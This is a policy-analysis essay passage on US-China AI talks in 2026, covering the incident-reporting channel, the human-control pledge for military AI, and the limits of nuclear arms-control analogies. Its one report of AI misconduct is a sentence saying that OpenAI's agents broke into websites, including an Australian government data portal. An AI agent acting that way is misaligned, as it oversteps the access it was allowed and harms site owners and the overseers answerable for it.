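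Days later, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The governments had again described one agreement in different words, but this time both terms referred to the same thing.

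The new American chip rule came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Xi still told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The official Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. This suggests that China does not drop talks every time it has a dispute with Washington.

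Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China needed to stop a spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). If she is right, Beijing kept talking because it was behind in chips. The Soviet Union had a similar motive in 1970, when it sought an agreement on missile defence.

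On 20 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. China's account had said only that AI should remain under human control. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Americans have not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would check compliance. At most, the two governments have agreed on a sentence, and that agreement may exist only in the American account. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen does not mention AI.

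It is unconfirmed whether the formal exchange promised for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had chosen 27 November for the exchange and were preparing for it under the trade consultations. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the exchange as due that month.

The timing of talks has again depended on politics. The predictions about limits remain untested because neither side has proposed any. Washington offered nuclear limits and Beijing refused them, but in AI the United States is both the leader and the reluctant side. Trump said in September that he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Trump's confidence in that lead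 makes him more willing to let officials talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

Neither Xi's remarks nor Bessent's list of topics included surveillance, the subject that a party afraid of losing power would most want to avoid. The omission fits the regime-insecurity explanation but is weak evidence for it, because there is no sign that the Trump administration asked to discuss surveillance.

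### Two proposals that borrow from nuclear history

In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*. They urged Biden and Xi to start talking about the dangers of AI at their coming summit, as American and Soviet leaders had learned to talk about nuclear war. They argued that the two countries had only a short time to set rules before others caught up, because only they had the talent, institutions and computing capacity to train the most advanced models.

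Kissinger and Allison's condition was that there should be only two leading powers, which can hold even if China is well behind the United States. The Soviet record gives some support for beginning early, because the 1963 test ban came long before parity, but it gives less support for seeking ceilings early.

Five days after Kissinger and Allison's article appeared, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to American export controls. The initiative shows what position Beijing would bring to the talks Kissinger and Allison wanted, though it was not a reply to them. China had attacked the test ban as a nuclear monopoly in much the same terms in 1963. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, where its weaker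 position in chips would be an advantage because most members would share it.

The second proposal comes from "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale. They expect a government that sees a rival about to gain a decisive lead in AI to sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then go on to attack power plants or even bomb data centres. Because each side knows this, neither would dare to seek dominance. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

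Deterrence would not require parity in AI either. China could be years behind in chips and still deter the United States if it could damage American data centres. This is close to the "asymmetric strategic stability" that Chinese nuclear specialists describe.

But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one important respect. Nuclear stability depends on each side's weapons being safe from attack, whereas this scheme needs each side's AI projects to be exposed to a first strike. A government that put its data centres underground would undermine the arrangement, even though protecting missiles in the same way makes nuclear deterrence more stable. A government can also detect a missile launch by radar, but it would have to guess from outside whether a rival's training run was about to produce something decisive, and a wrong guess could start a war.

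Washington would have to accept that China could cripple America's most valuable industry. Since American presidents will not even say that they accept vulnerability to Chinese nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine one choosing to accept this vulnerability.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

SALT I could limit launchers because each side could count the other's by satellite. Nobody can count AI capability this way, because a company can copy a model in minutes and a better training method can make the same chips far more productive. A treaty could in principle limit chips, which are easier to count because they come from a few factories and large data centres are visible from space. But it would then restrict the ingredient in which China is furthest behind, and inspectors would discover how many chips China had made, bought or smuggled. Beijing would have the same reason to refuse as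 it has had with missiles.

China hid the size of its missile force for decades, but its leading AI companies publish their models' parameters, so British and American officials can test the models without asking Beijing. The strongest American models are closed. Chinese companies have commercial reasons for openness, and the government could stop them, but so far the weaker side has been more transparent about its models. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that Chinese institutions are secretive by habit.

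Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies own most advanced AI, as Kissinger and Allison pointed out. This difference matters for the new incident channel because American officials can tell Moscow what American missiles are doing but may not know what a company's software is doing. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu wants to know who answers at each end and whether the agreement defines an "incident", which might include a stolen model or a market crash.

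The two governments may find it easier to agree on what companies must do. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover best practice in testing models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) also proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such duties would apply equally to a company with 100 units of computing power and one with 20, and would not lock in anyone's place in the race. If weakness is the main obstacle, China should find them fairly easy to discuss.

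The biggest difference from the nuclear case is that AI has no agreed idea of stability for China to resist. With nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders had to decide whether to accept a concept their rival had already developed. In AI the United States has no settled view of what a stable relationship would be, and Bessent describes keeping the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese and American specialists could work out the concept together, which would spare Beijing the awkwardness of adopting it from the country it most fears. But a common understanding of which weapons mattered and how many each side had eventually brought Moscow to negotiate, and the specialists would start without an equivalent for AI.
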